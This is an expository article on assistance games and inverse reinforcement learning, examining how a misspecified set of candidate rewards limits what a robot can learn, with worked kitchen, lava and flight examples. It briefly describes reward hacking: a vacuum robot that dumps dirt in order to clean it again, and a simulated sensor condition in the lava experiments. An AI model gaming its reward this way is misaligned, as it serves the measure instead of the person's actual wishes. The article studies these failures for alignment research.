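# Reward misspecification in assistance games and the problem of specifying the candidate rewards

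## Rewards, inference and assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, and be useful in the meantime. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version of the model and presented it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to act on what people value when people tend to misstate it.

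In an assistance game, the designer gives the machine a set of reward functions that the person might have, with a probability for each. As the machine learns about the person's wishes, it shifts probability among the members of that set. If the person's real reward function is not in the set, the machine cannot add it, however much it observes the person.

### Reward functions and features

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf down to a kitchen table, past a laptop and a person. They ran experiments of this sort on an arm with seven degrees of freedom.

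A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the arm, the cup, the laptop and the person. An *action* is a movement the arm can make, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or course of action, with higher numbers for what is better for the person. A Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions in sequence, consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

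Nobody can list a number for every possible path of a cup through a kitchen. Designers therefore build rewards out of *features*, which are measured aspects of a situation. Bobu and colleagues gave their arm three: effort (the sum of squared velocities along the path), the distance between cup and table, and how far the cup intrudes into a zone of fixed radius around the laptop. The reward of a path is then a weighted sum of its features:

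R(path) = θ·φ(path) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃

Here φ is the list of measurements and θ the list of weights. A person who worries about the laptop and nothing else has a large negative weight on the third feature and zeros elsewhere. (Bobu and colleagues write costs, which a person wants low; a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.)

The weighted sum makes the problem manageable because it represents the person's preferences with three numbers, but it also restricts which preferences can be represented. If the person wants the arm to keep the cup away from her body, no choice of weights can express this, because distance to her body is not one of the three features. The same problem arises when a neural network learns the features from data, or when θ indexes something other than weights, such as a target location or a set of tests that a computer program should pass, because the form of the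 reward function still determines in advance which preferences θ can represent.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise, whereas planning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem, beginning with a characterisation of all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are usually many, and they always include a reward of zero for everything, since that makes any behaviour optimal.

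One response to this surplus is to keep all the candidates and attach probabilities to them. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did so with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | behaviour) = P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(behaviour | θ′) × P(θ′)

P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability of candidate θ before any evidence, and the left-hand side is the *posterior*, its probability given the evidence. The denominator sums over every θ′ in the *candidate set* Θ (or integrates, if the candidates form a continuum). Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

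The remaining term, P(behaviour | θ), is the *human model*. It states how a person with reward θ would act. Assuming perfect choices would be rash, since one slip of the hand would then rule out the correct candidate for good. The usual assumption is that the person is *Boltzmann-rational* and chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

P(a | θ) = exp(β × R(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × R(a′; θ))

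The sum is over all the options a′ available to the person. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best option more reliably. When she acts over many steps, the action-value Q replaces R. Q is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted reward that follows.

Suppose the cup can take two paths. The direct path takes one unit of effort and crosses the laptop's zone, while the detour takes two units and avoids it. Candidate A puts a weight of −1 on each unit of effort and none on the laptop, so the direct path has a reward of −1 and the detour −2. Candidate B puts the same weight on effort but adds −3 for crossing the zone, so the direct path has a reward of −4 and the detour −2. With β = 1, a person with reward A takes the detour 27 per cent of the time and a person with reward B takes it 88 per cent of the time. If the robot starts at even odds and sees the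 person guide the arm along the detour once, its probability for B rises to 77 per cent. With β = 5, that probability would rise above 99 per cent, and with β = 0 the odds would stay even.

So β sets how much each observation counts. Its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of θ, because doubling every weight in θ and halving β gives the same choice probabilities. Bobu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring θ to have length one.

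### The assistance game

IRL alone does not make an assistant. A robot that inferred a person's reward from her morning routine and then adopted it would want coffee, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, when it ought to be making coffee for her. IRL also treats the person as someone who goes about her business unaware of any observer, whereas people who know that a robot is learning from them will explain and demonstrate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put both players into one game, which they define by these parts:

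| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | the set of states | positions of arm, cup, laptop and person |
| A_H, A_R | the actions of the human and of the robot | pushing the arm; moving the arm |
| T | transition probabilities, which depend on the state and both actions | how the cup moves when both act |
| Θ | the set of possible reward parameters | all the weightings of the three features |
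| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | the reward, which both players share | the weighted sum for the person's θ |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the initial distribution over states and reward parameters | the starting layout and the prior over weightings |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1 | how much later rewards count |

Each game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions, then receive the same reward and see each other's action. The human's policy can depend on θ, while the robot's can depend only on the history so far.

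Their office supplies example shows the difference from IRL. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where Θ is the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose θ = 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If she acts for herself alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot that has a uniform prior and expects such behaviour concludes that θ is above one half, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own two items but gains her 3.2 on the robot's. Because the reward is shared, she has a reason to teach the robot without anyone having to add teaching as a separate aim.

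The candidate set in this example excludes a person whose drawers are full and who would like the robot to make nothing. Every θ between 0 and 1 gives the mixed batch a value of 50, so none of them can represent that preference.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is a best pair of policies in which the players respond only to the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The posterior is therefore a sufficient summary of everything the robot has seen of the person, which greatly simplifies the computation. In such a solution, anything the robot learns about the person's wishes from her behaviour affects its actions only through its probabilities over Θ.

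An older model, from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), also takes the set of possible goals as given. In this model, a *hidden-goal* Markov decision process, a user picks a goal from a finite set, such as the dishes she might cook or the folders she might open, and an assistant sees her actions but not her goal. The user follows a fixed policy and is in effect part of the environment, so she has no incentive to teach the assistant. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed assistant would not know how the user behaves or how likely each goal is, and they give methods for estimating both.

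Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the set of candidate rewards, Θ, and the initial distribution, P₀, as given. The definition of the game doesn't include a way to produce or check either one. Because P₀ assigns probabilities only to members of Θ, the θ that the human receives at the start is always in Θ, so the candidate set can't be wrong within the game. It can be wrong when the game is used to model a real person, whose preferences didn't come from P₀. A theorem about optimal play gives that person no assurance unless their reward is in Θ.

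Recent work keeps the assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses nearly the same list of parts, with a Bayesian belief over candidate goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures performance as an average over draws of θ from a fixed distribution. However, the number of candidate rewards has grown. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier experiments mostly had around ten or fewer. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with some 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each goal is a finished arrangement of blocks, and a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it, so even this set can't represent a player who wants to build the roof herself.

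### Two faults with one name

"Reward misspecification" has two meanings. In the first, a designer writes down a single reward function, a *proxy reward*, that differs from what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so it earns the most by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. In the second, a designer supplies a set of candidate rewards, none of which is the true reward or close enough to it for the task. Bobu and colleagues call this "objective space misspecification"; a plainer term is a *misspecified candidate set*. In the kitchen, an engineer who programs the arm only to minimise effort has written a bad proxy if the person cares about the laptop. Letting the arm learn the weights on effort, table and laptop avoids that mistake, but the candidate set is still misspecified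 if the person cares about the distance to her body.

Misspecifying a proxy reward and misspecifying the set of candidate rewards are closely related faults. A proxy reward is equivalent to a candidate set with one member, whose prior probability is one, so no evidence can change the robot's belief in it. A robot that is uncertain over a larger set can correct errors in the reward, but only if the set includes the correction. Hadfield-Menell's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, traces both faults to missing features, which the designer leaves out of either the proxy or the model from which the robot learns.

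*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assume that a utility function is the right way to represent her values. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the true reward function that the assistant is trying to estimate does not exist. Every candidate set would then be misspecified, and adding candidates would not help. Even if this objection is wrong, the true reward may still be missing from Θ.

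In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, the host Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell how to choose the prior. Hadfield-Menell answered that a company with many users could fit one to data, and that a worst-case analysis should include as broad a set of utilities as possible. He added that "part of the question is actually just determining a good version of that set". He thought that missing features caused many of the failures that people fear in theory, and some that he believed had already occurred. His example was Facebook, which measured how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted it.

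Filan described the problem in terms of the prior's *support*, the candidates to which it gives more than zero probability. He said Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one whose support excludes the true hypothesis. In the two-path example, if the robot starts with 10 per cent on candidate B, four detours in a row bring it to 93 per cent. If it starts with zero, B's probability stays at zero after any number of detours, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood.

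Neither man quite said that omission from the candidate set is the main difficulty for assistance, and other problems could be the main one. Hadfield-Menell himself, in the same interview, judged existing methods of Bayesian inference too weak to track the right kinds of uncertainty in very advanced systems. Laidlaw and colleagues explain why so few researchers train assistants this way by naming the computation needed to plan under uncertainty about rewards and the lack of an accurate human model, but not the contents of Θ. Misspecification of the candidate set would be the main difficulty only if it still seriously impaired an assistant that had ample computing power and a faithful model of how people act.

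## Why an assistant needs a set of candidate rewards and a prior over it

A designer cannot foresee every situation an assistant will meet, so any single reward function she writes down omits something. An assistant that is certain of that reward function has no reason to learn from people what she omitted. Watching people would not be enough to identify the right reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The assistant therefore needs a set of candidates and a prior to weigh the ones that the evidence cannot separate, although it cannot recover a reward function that the set leaves out.

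Every step is open to objection, and the last one claims more than the others support.

### What designers leave out

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains its perception system on grass and dirt because she expects no other terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which its classifier has no category for and labels arbitrarily. The reward function turns that label into an arbitrary number, so the robot may drive straight into the lava.

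Testing does not reliably expose such gaps. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes another Alice, who wants a program to buy her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She begins with a weight of −1 on each dollar of the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stopover over a $7 nonstop flight. She adds a weight of −5 on stopovers, the program switches to the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight during training, nothing reminded her to penalise them, and it later buys one because it is cheap.

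Some tasks may be narrow enough to specify in full. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell discussed processor design, where perhaps ten metrics matter, but he thought that engineers often presume a task is narrow after too simple an analysis. He also said that a designer who notices a gap should add the missing element to her training environment. This works well, but only for the gaps she notices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is "too complex to codify exactly", so the agent has to optimise a proxy. That assumption is a judgement about designers and environments, and is more convincing for a household robot than for a thermostat.

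### Why certainty removes the reason to learn

A measure that Mindermann and colleagues use shows why a machine with only one candidate reward has nothing to gain by asking questions. They score each question the machine could put to its user by how much the answer should tell it about the true reward:

expected gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the machine knew her reward, and it measures the noise in her answers. When one candidate has all the probability, the two terms are equal and every question has an expected gain of zero. If asking carries any penalty, a machine that maximises expected reward will not ask.

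Only a machine that weighs its options by expected reward loses its reason to learn when it is certain of the reward. Assistance games describe this kind of machine, but designers could instead make a machine obey without calculating whether to. Filan suggested something like this on AXRP and called it "uncalculated deference". A later calculation about off switches bears on how well it works. Companies also correct deployed systems from outside, by retraining them when the companies' goals change.

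Uncertainty is not sufficient either. A machine that maximises expected reward and cannot learn more before it acts will choose whatever is best under the average of its candidate rewards, exactly as if it were certain of that average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point this out in an appendix. The uncertainty affects behaviour only if the machine can ask questions or is averse to risk.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

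Inverse reward design treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about the one she wants. She chose it with certain training scenes in mind, and it probably produces good behaviour in those scenes, but it may be weak evidence of what she wants in other scenes.

Call the proxy reward p and the training environment M. Let φ(p) be the average features of the paths that the robot takes in M when it optimises p. The probability that a designer with true weights θ writes p is then

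P(p | θ, M) = exp(β × θ·φ(p)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β × θ·φ(p′)) over every proxy p′ that she might have written. A proxy is likely if the behaviour it leads to in training scores well under θ, and β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(θ | p, M) ∝ P(p | θ, M) × P(θ)

Z(θ) is hard to compute because each of its terms requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In one, the robot samples a limited number of proxies. In the other, it runs ordinary IRL as if it had watched β demonstrations with the features φ(p), so more trust in Alice counts as more demonstrations.

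A small example shows where the useful doubt comes from. Suppose the training map has two paths to the target, one over three squares of dirt and the other over two of grass. Every candidate reward gives a penalty of 1 for each square of dirt. The penalty for a square of grass is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and the penalty for a square of lava is either 1 (with prior probability 90 per cent) or 20 (10 per cent). Alice writes a proxy that sends the robot over the dirt. Assume that half the proxies she might have written do this and half send it over the grass. With β = 1, she would write a dirt proxy 27 per cent of the time if her intended penalty for grass were 1, and 95 per cent of the time if it were 3. Seeing the dirt proxy therefore raises the probability that her intended penalty for grass is 3 from 50 to 78 per cent.

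The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every path, and neither θ·φ(p) nor Z(θ) depends on the lava weight. The proxy is therefore equally likely under every lava weight, and the posterior on the lava weight equals the prior, as long as the lava weight is independent of the other weights under the prior.

Now the robot goes to a new map, where it can cross one square of lava or make a detour over five squares of dirt. The expected penalty for crossing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, which is less than the detour's penalty of 5, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives into the lava. A robot that plans for the worst candidate reward compares 20 with 5 and takes the detour.

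Then remove the lava feature, so that the candidates differ only in what they charge for dirt and grass. The lava square is neither, so crossing it is free under every candidate:

| Candidates | Average cost of crossing | Worst-case cost of crossing | Cost of detour | Planning on the average | Planning for the worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| include lava weights | 2.9 | 20 | 5 | crosses | detours |
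| omit lava weights | 0 | 0 | 5 | crosses | crosses |

The cautious robot now crosses as readily as the other one, because it is cautious only where its candidate rewards differ, and they no longer do. It would still cross if faulty sensors registered the lava as grass, because the worst candidate would assign a penalty of 3, which is less than the penalty for the detour.

### What the lava experiments found

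Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps were lava. They counted the runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared their method with a robot that took the proxy literally.

In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators for terrain. One condition repeated the forgotten lava example, and the other imitated reward hacking, in which a machine collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the reward hacking condition, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but on the test map the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy reward literally might head for a lava square if it was close. Under inverse reward design, weight on either sensor explained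 the proxy equally well, so a cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The method reduced both kinds of failure.

The other two conditions removed the indicators. The robot instead saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and nobody told it which combination meant lava. When Alice's proxy was a linear function of those numbers, fitted to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, the method worked about as well as before. Some weightings penalised lava and fitted the proxy as well as those that didn't. When her proxy instead used the output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target, both robots did much worse. The classifier had to assign each lava square to one of those three categories, and it was quite likely to label at least one lava square a target.

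So a candidate set can cover lava without a feature called "lava" if the measurements distinguish it. The evidence comes only from small simulated maps and a simulated designer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave tests with human designers to future work.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner knows the reward of every tile on a grid almost exactly except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When it plans with the mean reward, the route through the unknown tile has a value of 8.0 and the route around it has a value of 5.2. When it plans for two standard deviations below the mean, the value of the route through the tile falls to 2.7 and the learner goes around. The researchers deliberately gave that tile a wide prior, which Alice could not have done for terrain she hadn't thought of.

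Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid unfamiliar pots of gold. Asking is better where possible. In the flight example, the proxy shows that Alice thinks the $7 nonstop flight is the best of those on offer, but not how she ranks the rest. Mindermann and colleagues have the program offer her two reward functions that ignore stopovers and differ on price and overnight flights. The first would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the second an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the program infers that she minds flying overnight more than paying an extra $2.

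Such comparisons can provide much more information than a single choice. A designer with perfect judgement who picks the best of N reward functions gives one of N possible answers. Comparing the functions in pairs can reveal her complete ranking, which is one of N! (N factorial) possibilities. In one experiment with simulated answers, as few as five randomly chosen small questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Most of the experiments used a million candidate rewards, and the simulated user's true reward was always one of them. The program could ask about overnight flights because "overnight" was already one of its features.

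### Why behaviour does not pick out one reward

If a designer's written reward is unreliable, the machine might ignore it and learn from what people do. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the limits of this approach in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a reward *partially identifiable* when several reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so that even unlimited observation cannot separate them. For any human model, they group together the reward functions that produce the same policy. Data can identify which group the human's reward function belongs to, but cannot determine which function in that group it is.

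A person's errors can reveal information about their reward function that optimal behaviour would not. The all-zero reward fits any behaviour if the person acts optimally, but under the Boltzmann-rational model it predicts random choice, so it does not fit a person with consistent preferences. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the optimal policy, but under the Boltzmann model it changes how often the person errs, so the scale can be recovered if β is known.

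Even then, behaviour cannot reveal *potential shaping*, which uses a function Φ that gives a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. Φ can be any such function. Each state's Φ is added when the person arrives and subtracted when she leaves, so after discounting, the additions cancel along any path, apart from −Φ at the starting state, which she cannot influence. Suppose Φ is 5 inside the laptop's zone in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Moving the cup into the zone adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Moving it out on the next step subtracts 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. A reward function that appears to favour approaching the laptop therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour, including errors, as one that doesn't.

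The ambiguity does not matter if every reward function that fits the evidence recommends the same action, because the machine can then pick any of them. Skalse and Abate show that, under each of the standard human models, the ambiguity is harmless when the machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but that this guarantee does not extend to new environments.

Suppose that moving the cup quickly across a kitchen spills it one time in ten. One reward function gives +1 for a safe arrival and −9 for a spill, so fast moves average zero. Another gives zero in both cases, so its average is the same. On a bumpier route where half of all fast moves end in a spill, the first function averages −4 and the second still gives zero. The machine could not have learned from behaviour in the first kitchen which function to use.

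An assistant will often be in this position, since it acts with its own body and in situations where it has not watched the person. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. Uncertainty about the human model increases this ambiguity, since a strange action may then reflect either a strange preference or a mistake. In general, the assistant needs something other than behaviour to choose between the rewards that remain.

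### Whether that something must be a prior

*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, seems to work without a prior, but it does not resolve the ambiguity between rewards. It assumes that a person with weights θ takes each path with a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(path)), and it looks for the single θ that makes her observed paths most likely. Maximising entropy determines what behaviour to expect from a given reward, since each reward function has exactly one maximum-entropy policy, but many reward functions share the same policy.

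In the lava example, a weight that the data don't determine keeps its starting value. The fitting procedure adjusts each weight by the difference between how often a feature occurs in the demonstrations and how often the model predicts it. On a map without lava, both frequencies are zero, so the lava weight never changes. If the programmer started it at zero, the robot ends up with a lava weight of zero and no uncertainty about it. Her starting value acts as a prior that puts all its probability on one number. The designer also still has to supply the features, which define the set of possible rewards.

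Worst-case planning uses a set of candidates without any probabilities. In the lava example, it made no difference whether the prior on ruinous lava was 10 per cent or 60. But without probabilities, even a very improbable candidate can determine the plan. Suppose the set also includes a candidate that gives a penalty of 20 for each square of dirt. The worst-case penalty is then 100 for the detour over five squares and 20 for the lava, so the robot drives into the lava. Alice's proxy, which sent the robot over dirt, is overwhelming evidence against this candidate, because a designer who penalized dirt so heavily would write such a proxy less than once in 10²³ tries. Worst-case planning ignores that evidence because it considers only the worst candidate in the set.

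Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing a sample of candidates from the posterior and planning for the worst of those. The sample will almost never include the absurd candidate, or the one in which lava is ruinous if its prior probability is one in a million. Which candidates the assistant guards against therefore still depends on the prior.

A condition on the rewards can also define the set. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the true reward must have a given correlation r with the proxy, measured over the situations that a reference policy visits. This makes the set easier to describe, but the result depends on the choice of r and the reference policy.

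To plan for the worst case, a designer must also choose a reference point to which all the candidates assign the same reward, and this choice affects what the robot does when it is uncertain. The reference point is needed because reward functions that differ only by a constant lead to the same behaviour. Inference therefore leaves the constants arbitrary, yet they determine which candidate looks worst. Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely for this reason. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average features of the training environment, which worked best in the lava experiments, the robot tries to recreate familiar conditions.

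The most serious counterexample is *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, in which the assistant has neither a prior nor a candidate set. The game lasts T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference θ from a finite set Θ and takes an action, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds for any sequence of preferences fixed before play, not just on average over draws from one distribution. For each action the person can take, the assistant runs a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm, which tries out responses and favours those that have earned high rewards. The assistant needs to know only which actions it can take and what reward it received.

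The algorithms limit *regret*, the amount by which the pair's total reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the guaranteed shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the person and assistant agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of policy, regret grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes only four times as many rounds.

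This disproves the claim that every assistant needs a prior, but doing without one has drawbacks. The assistant sees the reward as a number after every round, whereas the usual assistant has to infer it from the person's behaviour. A household robot would need an instrument that measured how satisfied the person was, and building that instrument means specifying her reward. The person's half of the method still uses the set Θ, and she would have to follow an elaborate optimisation procedure to choose her actions. The assistant also learns by trying things. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bad response loses at most one unit of reward. That limit is reasonable for an assistant that chooses someone's drink over thousands of rounds, but it understates the harm of driving into lava.

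Given these methods, the case for a prior is weaker than the case for a set of candidate rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL and worst-case planning both start from a given set. The regret-minimising assistant doesn't need one, but only because it can observe the reward directly.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which the prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions rather than over weights on named features. The designer chooses an average function and a *kernel*, which determines how strongly the values of any two options are correlated. This is far more flexible than three weights, but if the kernel treats lava and dirt as similar, the robot will apply what it has learned about dirt to lava.

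The person may also need to know the prior. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, her best action depends on the robot's current beliefs, which she can work out only because the prior is common knowledge. Real users don't know the prior, and a user who misjudges the robot's beliefs may demonstrate the wrong thing.

*The Specification Trap* objects that a prior describes what people tend to want, and that no amount of data can justify an assistant in using this description as a standard for how to act, because an "ought" does not follow from an "is". This counts against any claim that a prior fitted to data is morally correct, but it does not show how an assistant without a prior could choose between rewards that fit the data equally well.

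### Specification one level up

In principle, a person could write out her reward function in symbols so that the robot would not have to infer it. Filan raised this possibility on AXRP, and Hadfield-Menell answered with the example of a maze of three squares. By staying put or moving left or right, a person in the maze could spell out any message in binary, including her whole reward function. But there are many ways to encode preferences in binary, and the robot has to use the same one she does. If it uses another, it may act arbitrarily badly, and might even minimise what she wants. Hadfield-Menell said that this turned the original task into a "preference specification specification problem". If she instead solved the maze as well as she could, she would convey less, but the robot would need to assume only that people roughly do what they want, and her mistakes would probably be small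 where the stakes were high.

Hadfield-Menell was talking about codes, but a candidate set raises a similar difficulty. The designer specifies the range of things the robot can take her to want, rather than what she wants, and she can get that range wrong too.

Specifying a set of candidate rewards is easier than specifying the single correct one. Alice must get every weight right to write the correct reward function, but an adequate set only has to include that function or something close to it, and it can also include as many wrong ones as the computer can handle. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, she can specify only the features and leave the weights open.

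How much this helps depends on why she would have got the reward wrong. If she was unsure how bad grass is compared with a longer walk, a candidate set solves her problem. If she never thought of lava, she will probably leave it out of the list of features too. Her best option is then to give the robot raw measurements in which lava stands out even though nobody named it, as it did among the 50 numbers in the experiment.

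Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot saw each square only as raw red, green and blue values, its candidates would probably not include a good approximation to the true reward. Their map has yellow targets, green grass and red lava. On a screen, pure yellow is pure red plus pure green, so any reward that is a weighted sum of the three values must make a target worth as much as a square of lava and a square of grass together. No choice of weights can therefore make the target good and the other two bad.

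## What is inferred when the true reward is not among the candidates

A robot whose candidate rewards all omit something the person cares about still draws a conclusion about what she wants. Bayes' rule splits a total probability of one among the members of Θ, so some become more probable than others even if all of them fit her behaviour badly. In the long run, the probability concentrates on the candidates that best predict what she does in the scenes where the robot watches her, but optimizing those rewards may serve her poorly in other situations.

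### Low probability and zero probability

Filan's distinction between a prior that is merely off and one that excludes the truth is easiest to see in logarithms. For any two candidates θ and θ′,

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln[P(aᵢ | θ) / P(aᵢ | θ′)]

where the sum runs over the person's actions aᵢ. Suppose θ is the true reward and each action adds 0.4 to the sum on average. If θ starts at odds of one to a million, its log odds are −13.8, and it draws level after about 35 actions. At one to a billion, it needs about 52. Prior odds that are a thousand times worse therefore cost only 17 more observations. If θ starts at zero, its log odds are minus infinity, and no number of observations makes up the difference.

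If the candidates form a continuum, each individual candidate has probability zero. The true reward is then in the support of the prior if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it.

A low prior probability on the true reward can still do harm before the robot has enough evidence to overcome it. A robot that acts after ten observations behaves much the same whether that prior was one in a million or zero.

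### The candidates that predict behaviour best

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a posterior behaves as data accumulate, without assuming that the model is correct. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of parameters that he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the model, the support of the prior and the actual distribution of the data. The carrier contains only the true value if the model is correct, but otherwise it may contain several values, and the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming a correct model.

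Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models too rich for any finite list of parameters, and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. It gathers near the member of the model with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true distribution. If P(a) is the probability with which the person really takes action a, and P(a | θ) is the probability that candidate θ predicts, the divergence is

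D(θ) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / P(a | θ)]

The divergence D(θ) is zero if the predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. By the formula for posterior odds and the law of large numbers, each observation adds D(θ′) − D(θ) on average to the log odds of θ over θ′. As observations accumulate, the candidate with the smaller divergence gains steadily, and the prior odds, which enter only once, stop mattering.

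The theorem has four main conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- The smallest divergence is finite, so the nearest candidate doesn't rule out anything that actually happens. A Boltzmann-rational human model meets this condition because it gives every option some probability.
- The prior gives enough probability to the candidates around the nearest one.
- The model is not too complex, where complexity means roughly how many small pieces it takes to cover the model.

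If the list of candidates is finite and has one nearest member, and the human model is Boltzmann-rational, the last three conditions require only that the nearest member have a positive prior probability.

Nothing in the definition of D(θ) refers to how much reward the person would receive if the robot acted on θ. It compares predicted and actual choices, and only in the scenes where the robot observes them. (It also depends on the human model, which may have errors of its own.)

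### A worked example with three paths

Suppose the robot arm watches someone guide a cup along one of three paths. Path A runs near her body and near the laptop, B is far from both, and C is far from her body but near the laptop. She cares only about distance from her body, so A has reward 0, and B and C each have reward 1. With β = 2, she chooses A with probability 1/(1 + 2e²) = 0.063, and B and C with probability e²/(1 + 2e²) = 0.468 each.

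The robot has two candidate rewards, and neither depends on her body. "Avoid the laptop" gives a reward of 1 to B and 0 to the others, while "stay near the laptop" gives 1 to A and C and 0 to B.

| Path | Near her body? | Near the laptop? | Actual probability | Predicted by "avoid the laptop" | Predicted by "stay near the laptop" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.468 |
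| B | no | no | 0.468 | 0.787 | 0.063 |
| C | no | yes | 0.468 | 0.107 | 0.468 |
| Divergence (nats) | | | | 0.418 | 0.810 |

Each time she takes B, the log odds of "avoid the laptop" rise by 2.519. Each time she takes A or C, they fall by 1.481. The average gain is

0.063 × (−1.481) + 0.468 × 2.519 + 0.468 × (−1.481) = −0.094 + 1.180 − 0.694 = 0.392

This equals the difference between the two divergences. Starting from even odds, 20 observations raise the log-odds of "avoid the laptop" by 7.85 on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 2,500 to 1.

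Individual runs vary widely around that figure. In about one run in five, she takes B seven times or fewer out of 20, so the robot favours "stay near the laptop" instead. After 100 observations, the robot favours "stay near the laptop" in about 3 per cent of runs.

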